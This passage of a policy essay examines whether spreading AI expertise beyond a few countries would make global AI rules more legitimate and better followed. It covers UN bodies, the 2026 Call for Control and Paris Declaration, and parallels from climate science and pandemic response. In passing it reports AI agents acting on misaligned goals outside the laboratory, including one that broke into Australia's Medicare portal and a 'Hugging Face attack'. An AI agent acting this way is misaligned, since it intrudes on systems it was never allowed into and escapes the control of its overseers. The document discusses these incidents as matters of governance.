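Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require it to publish reliable information in a form outsiders can use, and to let them dispute how it accounts for itself. They rely on "external epistemic actors", people outside the institution who collect this information and interpret it for others. For AI rules, these would be independent experts who can read a test report and explain it to a minister. The standard requires that such experts exist and are free to speak, but not that every country has its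 own.

### The argument and whose compliance it concerns

The argument for spreading expertise has four steps:

1. Only a few countries have people who understand frontier AI well enough to write rules for it.
2. Those countries therefore write the rules.
3. Other governments trust the rules less because they had no part in writing them.
4. Governments that distrust the rules are less likely to follow them.

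Training experts in more countries would make global rules work better if few countries have experts now, governments need experts to help write rules, they trust the rules they help write, and they follow the rules they trust. The shortage of experts is real, at least for testing frontier models. The other three claims have obvious exceptions. A government can help write a rule without experts of its own, trust a rule that someone else wrote, or break a rule that it helped write.

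The effect of distrust on a rule also depends on who has to comply with it. A rule that makes developers test their models before release requires nothing of Peru. It does apply to OpenAI, and the American government is in the best position to make OpenAI comply. Peruvian distrust would harm the rule only if it changed what American developers or their government did.

### Who has taken part so far

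*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of an advisory body of 39 experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, compared seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. They included the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries were parties to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, were parties to none, and most of them were in the Global South.

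A lack of experts explains only part of this. Four of the initiatives came from existing clubs (the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe), which had chosen their members long before they discussed AI. China publishes more AI safety research than any country except the United States, yet it was not among the seven. The count also leaves out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted in 2021.

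Governments without frontier expertise also write AI policy, often about problems other than frontier risks. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries with a national strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The African Union's continental strategy, which drew on dozens of African experts, covers electronic waste, data centres' demand for water, job losses and the erosion of African knowledge. Giving African governments an equal part in writing global rules would improve input legitimacy, and the rules would probably cover more of these problems. But negotiators might then have less time for loss of control and biological weapons.

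Compared with the summit declarations, the International AI Safety Report has a broader group of advisers but a narrower group of writers. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated its advisory panel. Bengio, who works in Montreal, chairs the report, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. A government can therefore have a nominee who comments on drafts but nobody on the writing team. Authors' origins are also a poor guide to where they work. Chinasa Okolo helped write the first edition while at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Her co-author on the Global Majority study, Mubarak Raji, is a Nigerian lawyer at a university in Illinois.

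The UN went furthest towards equal representation when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, with no more than two from any country. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and the member states appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

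The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel's members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities and that science cannot guarantee AI agents will follow instructions.

The panel's wide membership did not settle whether people should trust it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, raised doubts in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it does not publish its members' interests. Its report presents a smooth consensus, although its mandate includes recording disagreement. The panel also criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet its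 report relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues say none of this proves capture. Their criticism concerns what Buchanan and Keohane would call integrity and transparency, which adding members from more countries would not improve.

The panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack, followed on 21 September. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together over the summer in a real system outside the laboratory. The brief appeared less than a month after reports by OpenAI and METR, which had seen the agents' records. The panel's forty experts, who come from every region, could interpret those records for the world's governments, but OpenAI, based in San Francisco,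 decided who saw them.

The resolution that set up the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and the panel times its reports to inform them. Every UN member has a seat in the Dialogue, including the 118 countries from the 2024 count, but the Dialogue can't make binding rules.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

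Two groups of governments tried to move faster than the UN in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish presidency's page lists 22 leaders, two of them Finnish, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press accounts of the signatories differ from this list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* described Singapore as the only Asian country involved.

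Of the first 20 signatories to the call for global oversight of frontier AI models, 11 are European, not counting Türkiye, two are African and none is Latin American. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but the United States and China had still not signed by late October.

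The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They call on governments and regional bodies to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". They do not specify a deadline or who would pay.

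Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders were taking the wrong approach. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against developers now. At the leaders' virtual meeting in October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a modest next step, a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as the aviation industry does.

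The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, after Emmanuel Macron, the French president, met remotely with other leaders and AI companies. Lists of its signatories changed as more joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states, ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

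The American and Chinese governments did not sign the international declaration on AI safety and security, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain signed without Google, which owns the country's only frontier developer.

The Paris signatories went further than the leaders behind the Call on sharing expertise. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods, benchmarks and risk assessments. They also want the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to make methods and results easier for countries in different regions to use. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered UK AISI's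 expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), while his Japanese counterpart, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. The Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

A public repository of results would help a ministry that already has two or three analysts, but it would do little for one that has none. It would also leave out the most important results, such as a finding that a model can help make a pathogen, because they are too sensitive to publish.

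The companies' promises are weaker than what the Call's signatories wanted. The Call demands mandatory testing before release, while the developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Their commitment to be able to shut models down covers training and internal use, so it would apply to the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents, but without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

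### Whether wide participation changes what host states do

Compliance matters most from governments that host frontier developers. The United States, China and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a general statement about AI risk. Their record since then gives a rough idea of whether the number of participants affects their willingness to sign.

| Text | Governments that signed | United States | China | Britain |
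|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Principles on military AI, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (at launch) | 20 and the European Commission | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

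The pattern is weak, but it doesn't suggest that wide support for a text makes the host countries more likely to sign. The only recent text the United States signed, the San Francisco Declaration, was one it led. As described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the declaration aims to protect the supply chains behind AI from theft, smuggling and economic pressure, and has little to do with the safety of models.

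The change of American administration explains the table better than the number of signatories does. The Paris statement's broad support, which included China, may even have put the Trump administration off. At the 2025 summit, Vice President JD Vance objected to European regulation and warned against working with authoritarian governments, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

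Chinese officials say they prefer wide agreements. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, proposes a global system centred on the UN. Yet China did not sign the Call, which is meant to build on UN mechanisms. China may object to verification, or to joining a text that European leaders had already written.

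Signing is also a poor measure of compliance. None of these texts is binding, so no government has had to choose between obeying one and protecting its companies. Older agreements on nuclear weapons are a harder test. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning these weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since.

American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks on the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three powers, and more than a hundred other countries later joined. France and China, which had no part in the talks, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

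The comparison with nuclear weapons understates the influence of countries without AI developers in one respect. Nuclear powers did not sell their warheads to the 122 states, whereas AI companies want to sell their models almost everywhere. Suppose a common safety rule costs a developer $50 million a year, and each of twenty small markets brings it $3 million in profit. The developer would leave any one of these countries rather than comply, but it would lose $60 million by leaving all twenty, so it would do better to comply. If four countries drop the rule, the remaining sixteen bring in $48 million, and the developer has a reason to leave them.

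In this example, trust among governments without frontier labs affects a lab's behaviour. A government that helped write the rule may be less willing to drop it when the developer or the American embassy offers something in return. But the effect depends much more on the size of the markets than on the number of countries, and the EU alone is worth more to a developer than all the small countries together. Expertise in twenty small countries would help hold such a coalition together, but nobody has yet tried to build one.

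### Small agreements and wide ones

Supporters of small agreements point out that companies from the United States and China build almost all the leading models, so few other states have anything to restrain. Two governments can also discuss secrets that neither would reveal to all 193 UN members, and inspectors would have only a few sites to visit. A demanding rule that two states follow may improve safety more than a vague one that every state signs.

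A small group of countries does not always act quickly. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but VOA reported that it was not yet working in mid-November and that communication still relied mainly on senior officials contacting each other directly.

The case for wide agreements is that both the harm and the technology cross borders. The organisations that OpenAI has warned about its agents are spread around the world, but a pact between Washington and Beijing might never require anyone to warn a hospital in Nairobi. Developers could also move training to a country outside the pact, and the Gulf states are already building large data centres. Incident reporting needs cooperation from the victims' governments, whose logs may hold the only evidence of an intrusion. Compliance by countries without labs therefore matters a great deal on these issues, and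 a government that distrusts the scheme may withhold its evidence.

Host states might also write rules that mainly protect their own companies. They could limit other countries' access to advanced models or chips in the name of safety, as the American order of June 2026 did for a few weeks. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, outsiders have little reason to complain if two governments restrain only themselves and publish enough for others to check, but much more reason if the rule restrains outsiders too. The consent of a wide group of states therefore matters more for a rule about who may buy chips than for a joint limit on American and Chinese training runs.

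The usual compromise is to start with a few states and admit others later. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements produce deeper cooperation if they begin with the states that want it most and add reluctant ones over time. For AI, the keenest states include Norway and Finland, while the states that would have to restrain their developers are reluctant. An agreement among the keen states can set up incident reporting and shared testing, but it can't limit American training runs.

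The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, is a possible middle course because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) predicts that AI will be prominent on the G20's agenda. Most of the 118 countries would still have no seat of their own in a G20 agreement, although the African ones would have some voice through the African Union.

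### A seat at the table and the expertise to use it

A seat lets a government speak, vote or refuse to sign, but the government needs expertise to judge what it is voting on. At launch, only four of the 20 countries that backed the Call (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) were founding members of the international network of safety institutes, along with the European Commission. The others can support mandatory testing without being able to run or check a test themselves.

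The difference would show as soon as governments negotiated the Call's capability thresholds. Suppose the draft required states to meet when a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A delegate with a good adviser would ask whether the figure counts later rounds of training, and whether a model below it could become just as dangerous with better tools, while a delegate without one could vote with an ally, trade the vote for something else or oppose the text on principle. Once the treaty was in force, somebody would also have to announce that a model had passed the threshold. If only the developer and two or three institutes could tell, every other member would have to trust them.

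Local training alone would not quickly fix this. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and Kenya or Ghana would struggle to match the salaries that draw them away. But a country needs far fewer people to negotiate than to run a testing institute. One official who understands evaluations and stays for ten years may be enough to ask the right questions.

Governments can also share advisers. Since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva, which is separate from the World Trade Organization, has given developing countries low-cost legal advice on trade rules and represented them in disputes. Its lawyers work for the countries that hire them, so those countries can trust their advice more easily than the other side's. A similar centre for AI could serve dozens of delegations with perhaps twenty specialists and would cost much less than dozens of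 national institutes.

The centre would need to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers and UK AISI, so its independence would depend on who paid its staff and where they expected to work next. It would also need to see results from unreleased models. Governments' promise to publish results under the Paris Declaration covers only non-sensitive ones, so the centre's clients could learn about the rest only if developers or the leading institutes agreed to share them in confidence.

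## Lessons from climate science and global health

Governments argued about their dependence on foreign experts in climate science and global health long before they faced the same question in AI. Since 1990, poorer countries have had to judge climate assessments written mostly by scientists in Europe and North America, and they have been sending virus samples to laboratories in rich countries for even longer. Experience in both fields shows what problems concentrated expertise caused and what changed when more countries had their own experts.

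### Who writes the climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, reviews published climate research for governments every five to seven years. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them. For the seventh assessment, due by 2029, the bureau chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC (2025).

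About 100 people wrote the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, and 11% of them worked in the global south, meaning Africa, Latin America, Asia without Japan, and the Pacific islands. Tandon (2023) found in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* that this share had reached 38% by the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023. The American share fell from almost 30% to about 10% over the same period. In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) counts 42% from the global south for the seventh assessment.

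The IPCC itself gives 51%, partly because its category includes formerly communist countries with "economies in transition". Some authors also work outside their home countries. Half of the new authors are citizens of global south countries, and 28 of the 59 who work in Britain are citizens of other countries. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but about 70 authors, while Europe has more than 200.

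The wider spread of authors probably helped the seventh assessment continue after the Trump administration pulled out of a planning meeting in China in February 2025 and reportedly ordered federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who is listed as retired. Even so, 55 people at American institutions are taking part. A similar order in 1990, when almost a third of the authors were American, would have disrupted the work more.

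Being listed as an IPCC author does not guarantee influence. *Participant Diversity*, a chapter on the IPCC, points out that authors also need money to attend meetings and a chance to speak in them. A scheme described in ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* now pays for 57 junior scientists to support lead authors from developing countries. The IPCC's physical science working group has consistently had the lowest share of authors from the global south.

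An international body can change its list of authors more easily than the research they review. PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* reports that most of this research still comes from rich countries, which leaves the findings thin on threats to poorer ones. An author from Malawi can point out a gap, but she can't cite studies that nobody has done. The authorship record therefore shows that an international body can widen its membership over thirty years, but not that its conclusions became more accurate as a result.

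### A dispute over counting emissions

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, published estimates attributing nearly half of global warming to developing countries. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They objected mainly to how WRI had shared out the earth's natural sinks, the oceans and forests that absorb part of what people emit.

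The World Resources Institute (WRI) divided the sinks among countries in proportion to their emissions, so the largest polluter got the largest allowance. The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) divided them in proportion to population. Suppose a rich country emits 80 units and has 20 million people, a poor one emits 20 units and has 80 million, and the sinks absorb 50 units. WRI's method credits the rich country with 40 units and the poor one with 10. Their excess emissions are then 40 and 10 units, so the rich country is responsible for 80% of the problem. CSE's method credits them with 10 and 40 units. The rich country then has an excess of 70 units and the poor one has allowance to spare, so the rich country is responsible for all of it.

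*Debate renewed on blame for global warming* (Jodha, 1992), an outside comment reprinted in CSE's magazine, gives the actual figures. Under CSE's method, the American share rose from 17% to 27.4% and China's fell from 6.4% to 0.57%. The developed countries' share rose from 52.6% to 67%, and to 78.5% with better data on deforestation.

Other choices matter as much. The United Nations University published these comparisons of American and Indian emissions in the late 1980s:

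| What is counted | American emissions as a multiple of India's |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, whole country, 1987 | 7.9 |
| Carbon dioxide, per person, 1986 | 27 |
| Carbon dioxide since 1950, per person | 55 |
| Carbon dioxide and methane, immediate warming effect, 1987 | About 3 |
| Carbon dioxide and methane, effect over 500 years, 1987 | 5.7 or 6.7 |

The range in the last row depends on whether the calculation includes methane's indirect effects. American negotiators tended to favour counting methane, which made their country's share look smaller.

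CSE's method had critics too. Harold Brookfield, a geographer in Canberra, thought population was irrelevant to dividing up natural sinks, and accused Agarwal and Narain of "ingenious data manipulation of their own". Daniel Théry, in France, mostly sided with CSE. He noted that WRI's index could not be calculated for 1968 or for 1974 to 1978, because atmospheric methane fell in those years. *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions* (Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra, 1992) also re-examined WRI's figures.

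The harm from concentration here was that a much-publicised report presented a political choice as a measurement. Two writers in Delhi exposed this without a laboratory, and the arithmetic confirms that they were right about how much the choice mattered. Their effect on policy is much less certain. The 1992 climate convention put heavier duties on rich countries, but developing countries were already demanding this when the IPCC met between 1988 and 1990. Someone in Washington could have done the same calculations, as Théry did in France, but the first people to object came from a country that the method put at a disadvantage.

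AI regulators will face similar choices. A test that measures the average harm per conversation could rank two models in the opposite order from a test that measures the worst single failure.

### Methane from Indian rice fields

The US Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that India's flooded rice fields released about 38 million tonnes of methane a year, extrapolating from measurements in American and European fields. Measurements in India suggested about 3 million tonnes. Indian scientists reported this lower figure at IPCC meetings, but Parashar (1994) acknowledges in *Methane budget from paddy fields in India* that it rested on limited data.

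In 1991 India launched a national campaign to settle the question, in which the National Physical Laboratory in Delhi coordinated institutes across the main rice-growing regions. A later paper with the same title, *Methane budget from paddy fields in India* (1996), gives a total of about 4 million tonnes, almost 90% below the American estimate. The measured rates ranged from slightly below zero, where the soil absorbed methane, to 84 milligrams per square metre per hour.

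Water and soil explain much of the difference. Many Indian farmers let their fields dry out during the season, which lets oxygen into the soil. *Scientific basis for establishing country greenhouse gas estimates for rice-based agriculture* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2002) used a decade of measurements and found that constantly flooded fields released 15.3 grams of methane per square metre in a season, while fields that dried out several times released 2.2. India harvests about 42 million hectares of rice. Even if every field had stayed flooded all season, these rates would give a total of about 6.5 million tonnes. A total of 38 million tonnes would require rates about six times as high.

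The Indian figure was also biased. India Environment Portal's *High carbon in paddy fields questions India's methane emission levels* reports that most of the measurements came from soils low in organic carbon, which produce less methane. A University of Calcutta team found higher emissions in eastern India and put the national total at around 5 million tonnes. This correction also came from local researchers, and it was much smaller than the original error.

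This is the strongest of the climate cases because the error was large and repeated measurements confirmed it. India also had an interest in a low figure, but later studies came close to the campaign's result, and one raised the figure. The measurements had to be made in India, but a visiting American team with the right equipment could have made them and found the same thing. A foreign team had less reason to pay for the work, however.

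### Extreme weather without records

Attribution studies estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave, flood or drought. Scientists compare the yearly chance of such an event in today's climate with its chance in a climate without human emissions. If the chance is 1 in 50 now and would otherwise have been 1 in 200, climate change has made the event four times as likely. Estimating these chances for a rare event requires decades of reliable weather records, as well as climate models that work for the region.

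Many poor countries lack adequate records of weather and disasters. In May 2023, floods and landslides around Lake Kivu killed more than 500 people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The research group World Weather Attribution could not determine the role of climate change because it had too little rainfall data. In 2020, Luke Harrington and Friederike Otto pointed out that a leading disaster database listed only two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths. It listed 83 in Europe over the previous forty years, with more than 140,000 deaths. Africa is hot and populous, so the difference must be largely due to record-keeping.

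Studies in poorer countries can also correct the assumption that climate change is always to blame. UN officials described hunger in southern Madagascar in 2021 as the first famine caused by climate change. A World Weather Attribution team that included Malagasy scientists concluded that natural variation in rainfall and widespread poverty mattered more than climate change.

The shortage of attribution studies is well documented, but its harm is harder to measure. People can tell that a town needs flood warnings without an attribution study, and better warnings would save more lives than a better estimate of what caused the rain. The shortage matters more when governments argue about compensation, because countries with the fewest records have the least evidence to offer.

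### How officials judged foreign science

If more countries took part in assessments, their governments might trust the results more. In his 1999 study *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, Frank Biermann found that international assessments had some influence on Indian policy, but not much. He gave three main reasons: global environmental problems ranked low on India's agenda, the country lacked independent research on them, and few experts from the global south took part in the assessments. More participation might have helped with the last of these but would have done little about the low priority, and a study of one country can't show how much each reason mattered.

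Indian experts later helped force the IPCC to correct a serious mistake in its 2007 assessment, which claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2009 India's environment ministry published a review by a retired Indian glaciologist that found no evidence of such rapid loss. Rajendra Pachauri, who had helped to re-examine WRI's figures in 1992 and now chaired the IPCC, dismissed the review as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. An Austrian glaciologist had also warned of the error, and the 2035 date itself traced back to an Indian scientist's remarks to a British magazine.

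In *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South*, Lahsen (2009) reported that Brazilian officials distrusted their own country's scientists, drawing on ten years of research among both groups during a large international study of the Amazon. Scientists in the study disagreed about whether undisturbed forest absorbs more carbon than it releases. European teams and their Brazilian partners measured at many sites and found large net absorption, in some places up to six tonnes per hectare a year. American teams worked mostly at one site and found the forest roughly neutral or a net source of carbon.

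Part of the disagreement came from the instruments. Towers above the trees measure carbon dioxide in moving air, so they can miss gas that the forest releases on still nights. The Americans corrected for this with a mathematical filter that the Europeans distrusted. By 2006 the two groups were much closer. American scientists favoured estimates below half a tonne per hectare, while Europeans and Brazilians favoured half a tonne to one tonne. Teams from different places, with different sites and methods, had exposed each other's errors, which supports the case for variety in research.

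Most of the Brazilian scientists and newspapers that Lahsen studied favoured a high estimate of how much carbon the forest absorbs, partly because it strengthened the case for paying Brazil to protect the forest. The officials who set Brazil's position in climate negotiations opposed such payments and rejected the high estimate. Some of them argued that the scientists' foreign training and contacts had biased them towards foreign interests. The officials' view of the forest was closer to that of the American scientists.

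The officials also had environmental reasons, since they worried that loggers would move elsewhere and that rich countries would buy credits instead of cutting their use of fossil fuels. Their distrust may therefore have been partly a convenient argument for a policy they already preferred. Duarte, in *Trust at the Climate Science-Policy Interface*, describes a further disagreement, over whether Brazil should create its own version of the IPCC.

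Lahsen's evidence comes from one country and mainly from interviews, but it is enough to refute the assumption that governments automatically trust an assessment because their own citizens took part. This lesson transfers to AI more easily than the climate measurements do, because it concerns people. A Kenyan researcher who trained in Berkeley on a Californian grant may be the adviser her minister needs, but the minister may still dismiss her as a spokesperson for American interests. Local funding and a post in a national institution would make that charge harder to sustain.

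### Indonesia's flu samples

For decades, countries have sent flu samples to a laboratory network coordinated by the World Health Organization. The leading laboratories choose strains for vaccines, and companies make and sell the vaccines, mostly in rich countries. By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed 58 of the 75 people in Indonesia with confirmed infections. Indonesia's government stopped sharing samples in early 2007, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample without asking permission.

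Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, argued that the country was giving away virus samples and would not be able to afford the vaccines made from them. Her critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was changing or whether existing vaccines would work. Both arguments had merit. Indonesia agreed in 2007 to resume sharing but sent few samples for several years.

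The WHO's members began negotiating new terms in 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, manufacturers that receive pandemic flu viruses from the network sign contracts to provide benefits they choose from a list. For example, they can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve that share at affordable prices. Companies also pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs, and part of the money goes to laboratories in developing countries.

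Indonesia's refusal clearly led to the framework, since the negotiations began as a direct response. Whether the framework works is unknown, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. In that pandemic, before the framework existed, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. They again got vaccines first during COVID-19, which the framework did not cover because it applies only to flu viruses.

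Indonesia had influence because it held virus samples that the WHO's influenza network needed and could not get elsewhere, not because of its scientific expertise. Few countries have an equivalent in AI, because developers can train and test a model without anything from Indonesia or most other countries. The closest equivalent is access to a market, and Indonesia's, with about 285 million people, is larger than most. A state could also hold the only records of an attack on its systems, but refusing to share them would hurt other victims before it hurt the developer.

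### The laboratories that found Omicron

In November 2021, private laboratories in South Africa noticed that a common COVID-19 test, which looks for three of the virus's genes, was finding only two in a growing number of samples. This meant that the third had mutated. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana sequenced samples, found an unusual number of mutations, and shared the genetic data. South Africa announced the discovery on 25 November. A day later, the WHO named the variant Omicron and classified it as a variant of concern, 17 days after the earliest confirmed sample was collected. Delta, first found in India in samples from October 2020, took about seven months to receive the same classification.

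The difference is only partly due to the southern African laboratories. Omicron initially spread faster than Delta had, and by late 2021 scientists around the world were looking for new variants. Hong Kong found Omicron in a traveller at about the same time, and Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken before the announcement. Someone else would probably have noticed the unusual sequence within a week or two. South African scientists could also show that cases were rising quickly in the province around Johannesburg, which gave reason to take the sequence seriously.

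The warning about Omicron gave other countries about a month before the variant became dominant there. Britain used that time to speed up booster vaccinations. The number of lives this saved is hard to estimate, but there is good evidence that local capacity made the warning come earlier.

Botswana and South Africa responded to COVID-19 with laboratories built for other purposes. Botswana's scientists worked at an HIV research partnership with Harvard University that dated from 1996, and South Africa's had years of experience sequencing HIV and tuberculosis. Because they used their general skills every day, they may have been readier for a new threat than a specialist centre waiting for a pandemic would have been. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent is a competent government cybersecurity team, which a middle-sized country can justify even if no AI agent ever attacks it.

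Britain and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days of the discovery of the Omicron variant, although it was already in Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans penalised the country for being good at sequencing. Both governments lifted the restrictions within about five weeks, but health officials elsewhere had seen that reporting a variant early can lead to travel bans.

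### Programmes with one donor

In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid. By March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, which closed in July. The United States had been providing nearly three-quarters of donor governments' funding for HIV programmes in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving accounts for about the same share of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list of AI safety donors.

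South Africa, which pays for most of its HIV programme and buys its own drugs, lost about 17% of the programme's budget. Thousands of health workers lost their jobs, and testing and prevention suffered, but the government could keep supplying treatment. Countries such as Mozambique, which depended on American money for most of their HIV services, had much less to fall back on, and local skill made little difference without money to pay nurses.

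The cuts also stopped work that kept governments informed. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected data on births, deaths and disease in about 90 countries since 1984, lost their American funding in February 2025. Other donors, including the Gates Foundation, later paid to finish some of the surveys. An American-funded famine warning system went offline for about five months. Both programs had staff and partners in many countries, but this geographic spread did not protect them from the loss of a single funder.

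The cuts did harm, but how much is less certain. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency, projected in 2025 that a permanent loss of American HIV funding would cause about 4 million extra deaths by 2029. A study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million by 2030 from the wider aid cuts. Both models assume that the lost services are not replaced, but the United States exempted some HIV treatment from the freeze, and Congress protected part of the HIV budget. The projections are therefore better evidence of how much depended on one donor than of how many people have died.

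### How far the comparison holds

Weather, rice fields and viruses have to be measured where they are, but a frontier model runs on servers and behaves much the same wherever the tester lives. The evidence about AI risk is in several places:

| What someone needs to know | Where the evidence is | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| How much methane a rice field releases | In the field | Anyone with instruments and permission to work there |
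| Whether a new virus variant is spreading | In patients | Local clinics and laboratories |
| What a closed model can do | On the developer's servers | The developer and the testers it admits |
| What an open-weight model can do | In the published parameters | Anyone with enough compute |
| Whether a model is safe in Hausa | In its answers | Anyone with access to the model and fluent graders |
| What an AI agent did to a hospital's network | In the hospital's logs and the developer's records | Each of them, for its own part |

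For closed models, the comparison with climate science mostly fails. If UK AISI finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, testers in Nairobi don't need to repeat the test to learn whether this is true in Kenya. Distributed testing still helps to check results and protect against political shocks, but it isn't needed in the way local rain gauges are. The obstacle is also different because developers control access to their records. India could measure its own rice fields because no company owned them, and any scientist with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air. Adding authors from the global south to an AI assessment would not give them access to a developer's records.

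The comparison works better for AI's effects. The American estimate of Indian methane and an English-only safety test both rest on the mistaken assumption that a measurement made in one place holds in another. In the AfriGuard tests, however, the safety gap between languages was far smaller for the best commercial models than for small open-weight ones. Local testing is therefore most valuable for the cheap models that people in poorer countries are most likely to run themselves.

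Developers can also fix many problems centrally, whereas every country had to deal with Omicron separately after South African scientists found it. If a tester in Lagos shows that a closed model gives dangerous advice in Yoruba, the developer can correct it for every user at once. One good tester can therefore do a lot of good from anywhere, provided the company listens to her. Open-weight models are more like viruses, because a correction does not reach the copies already in use. The police, banks and hospitals that deal with the victims will often be the ones who find misuse of those models.

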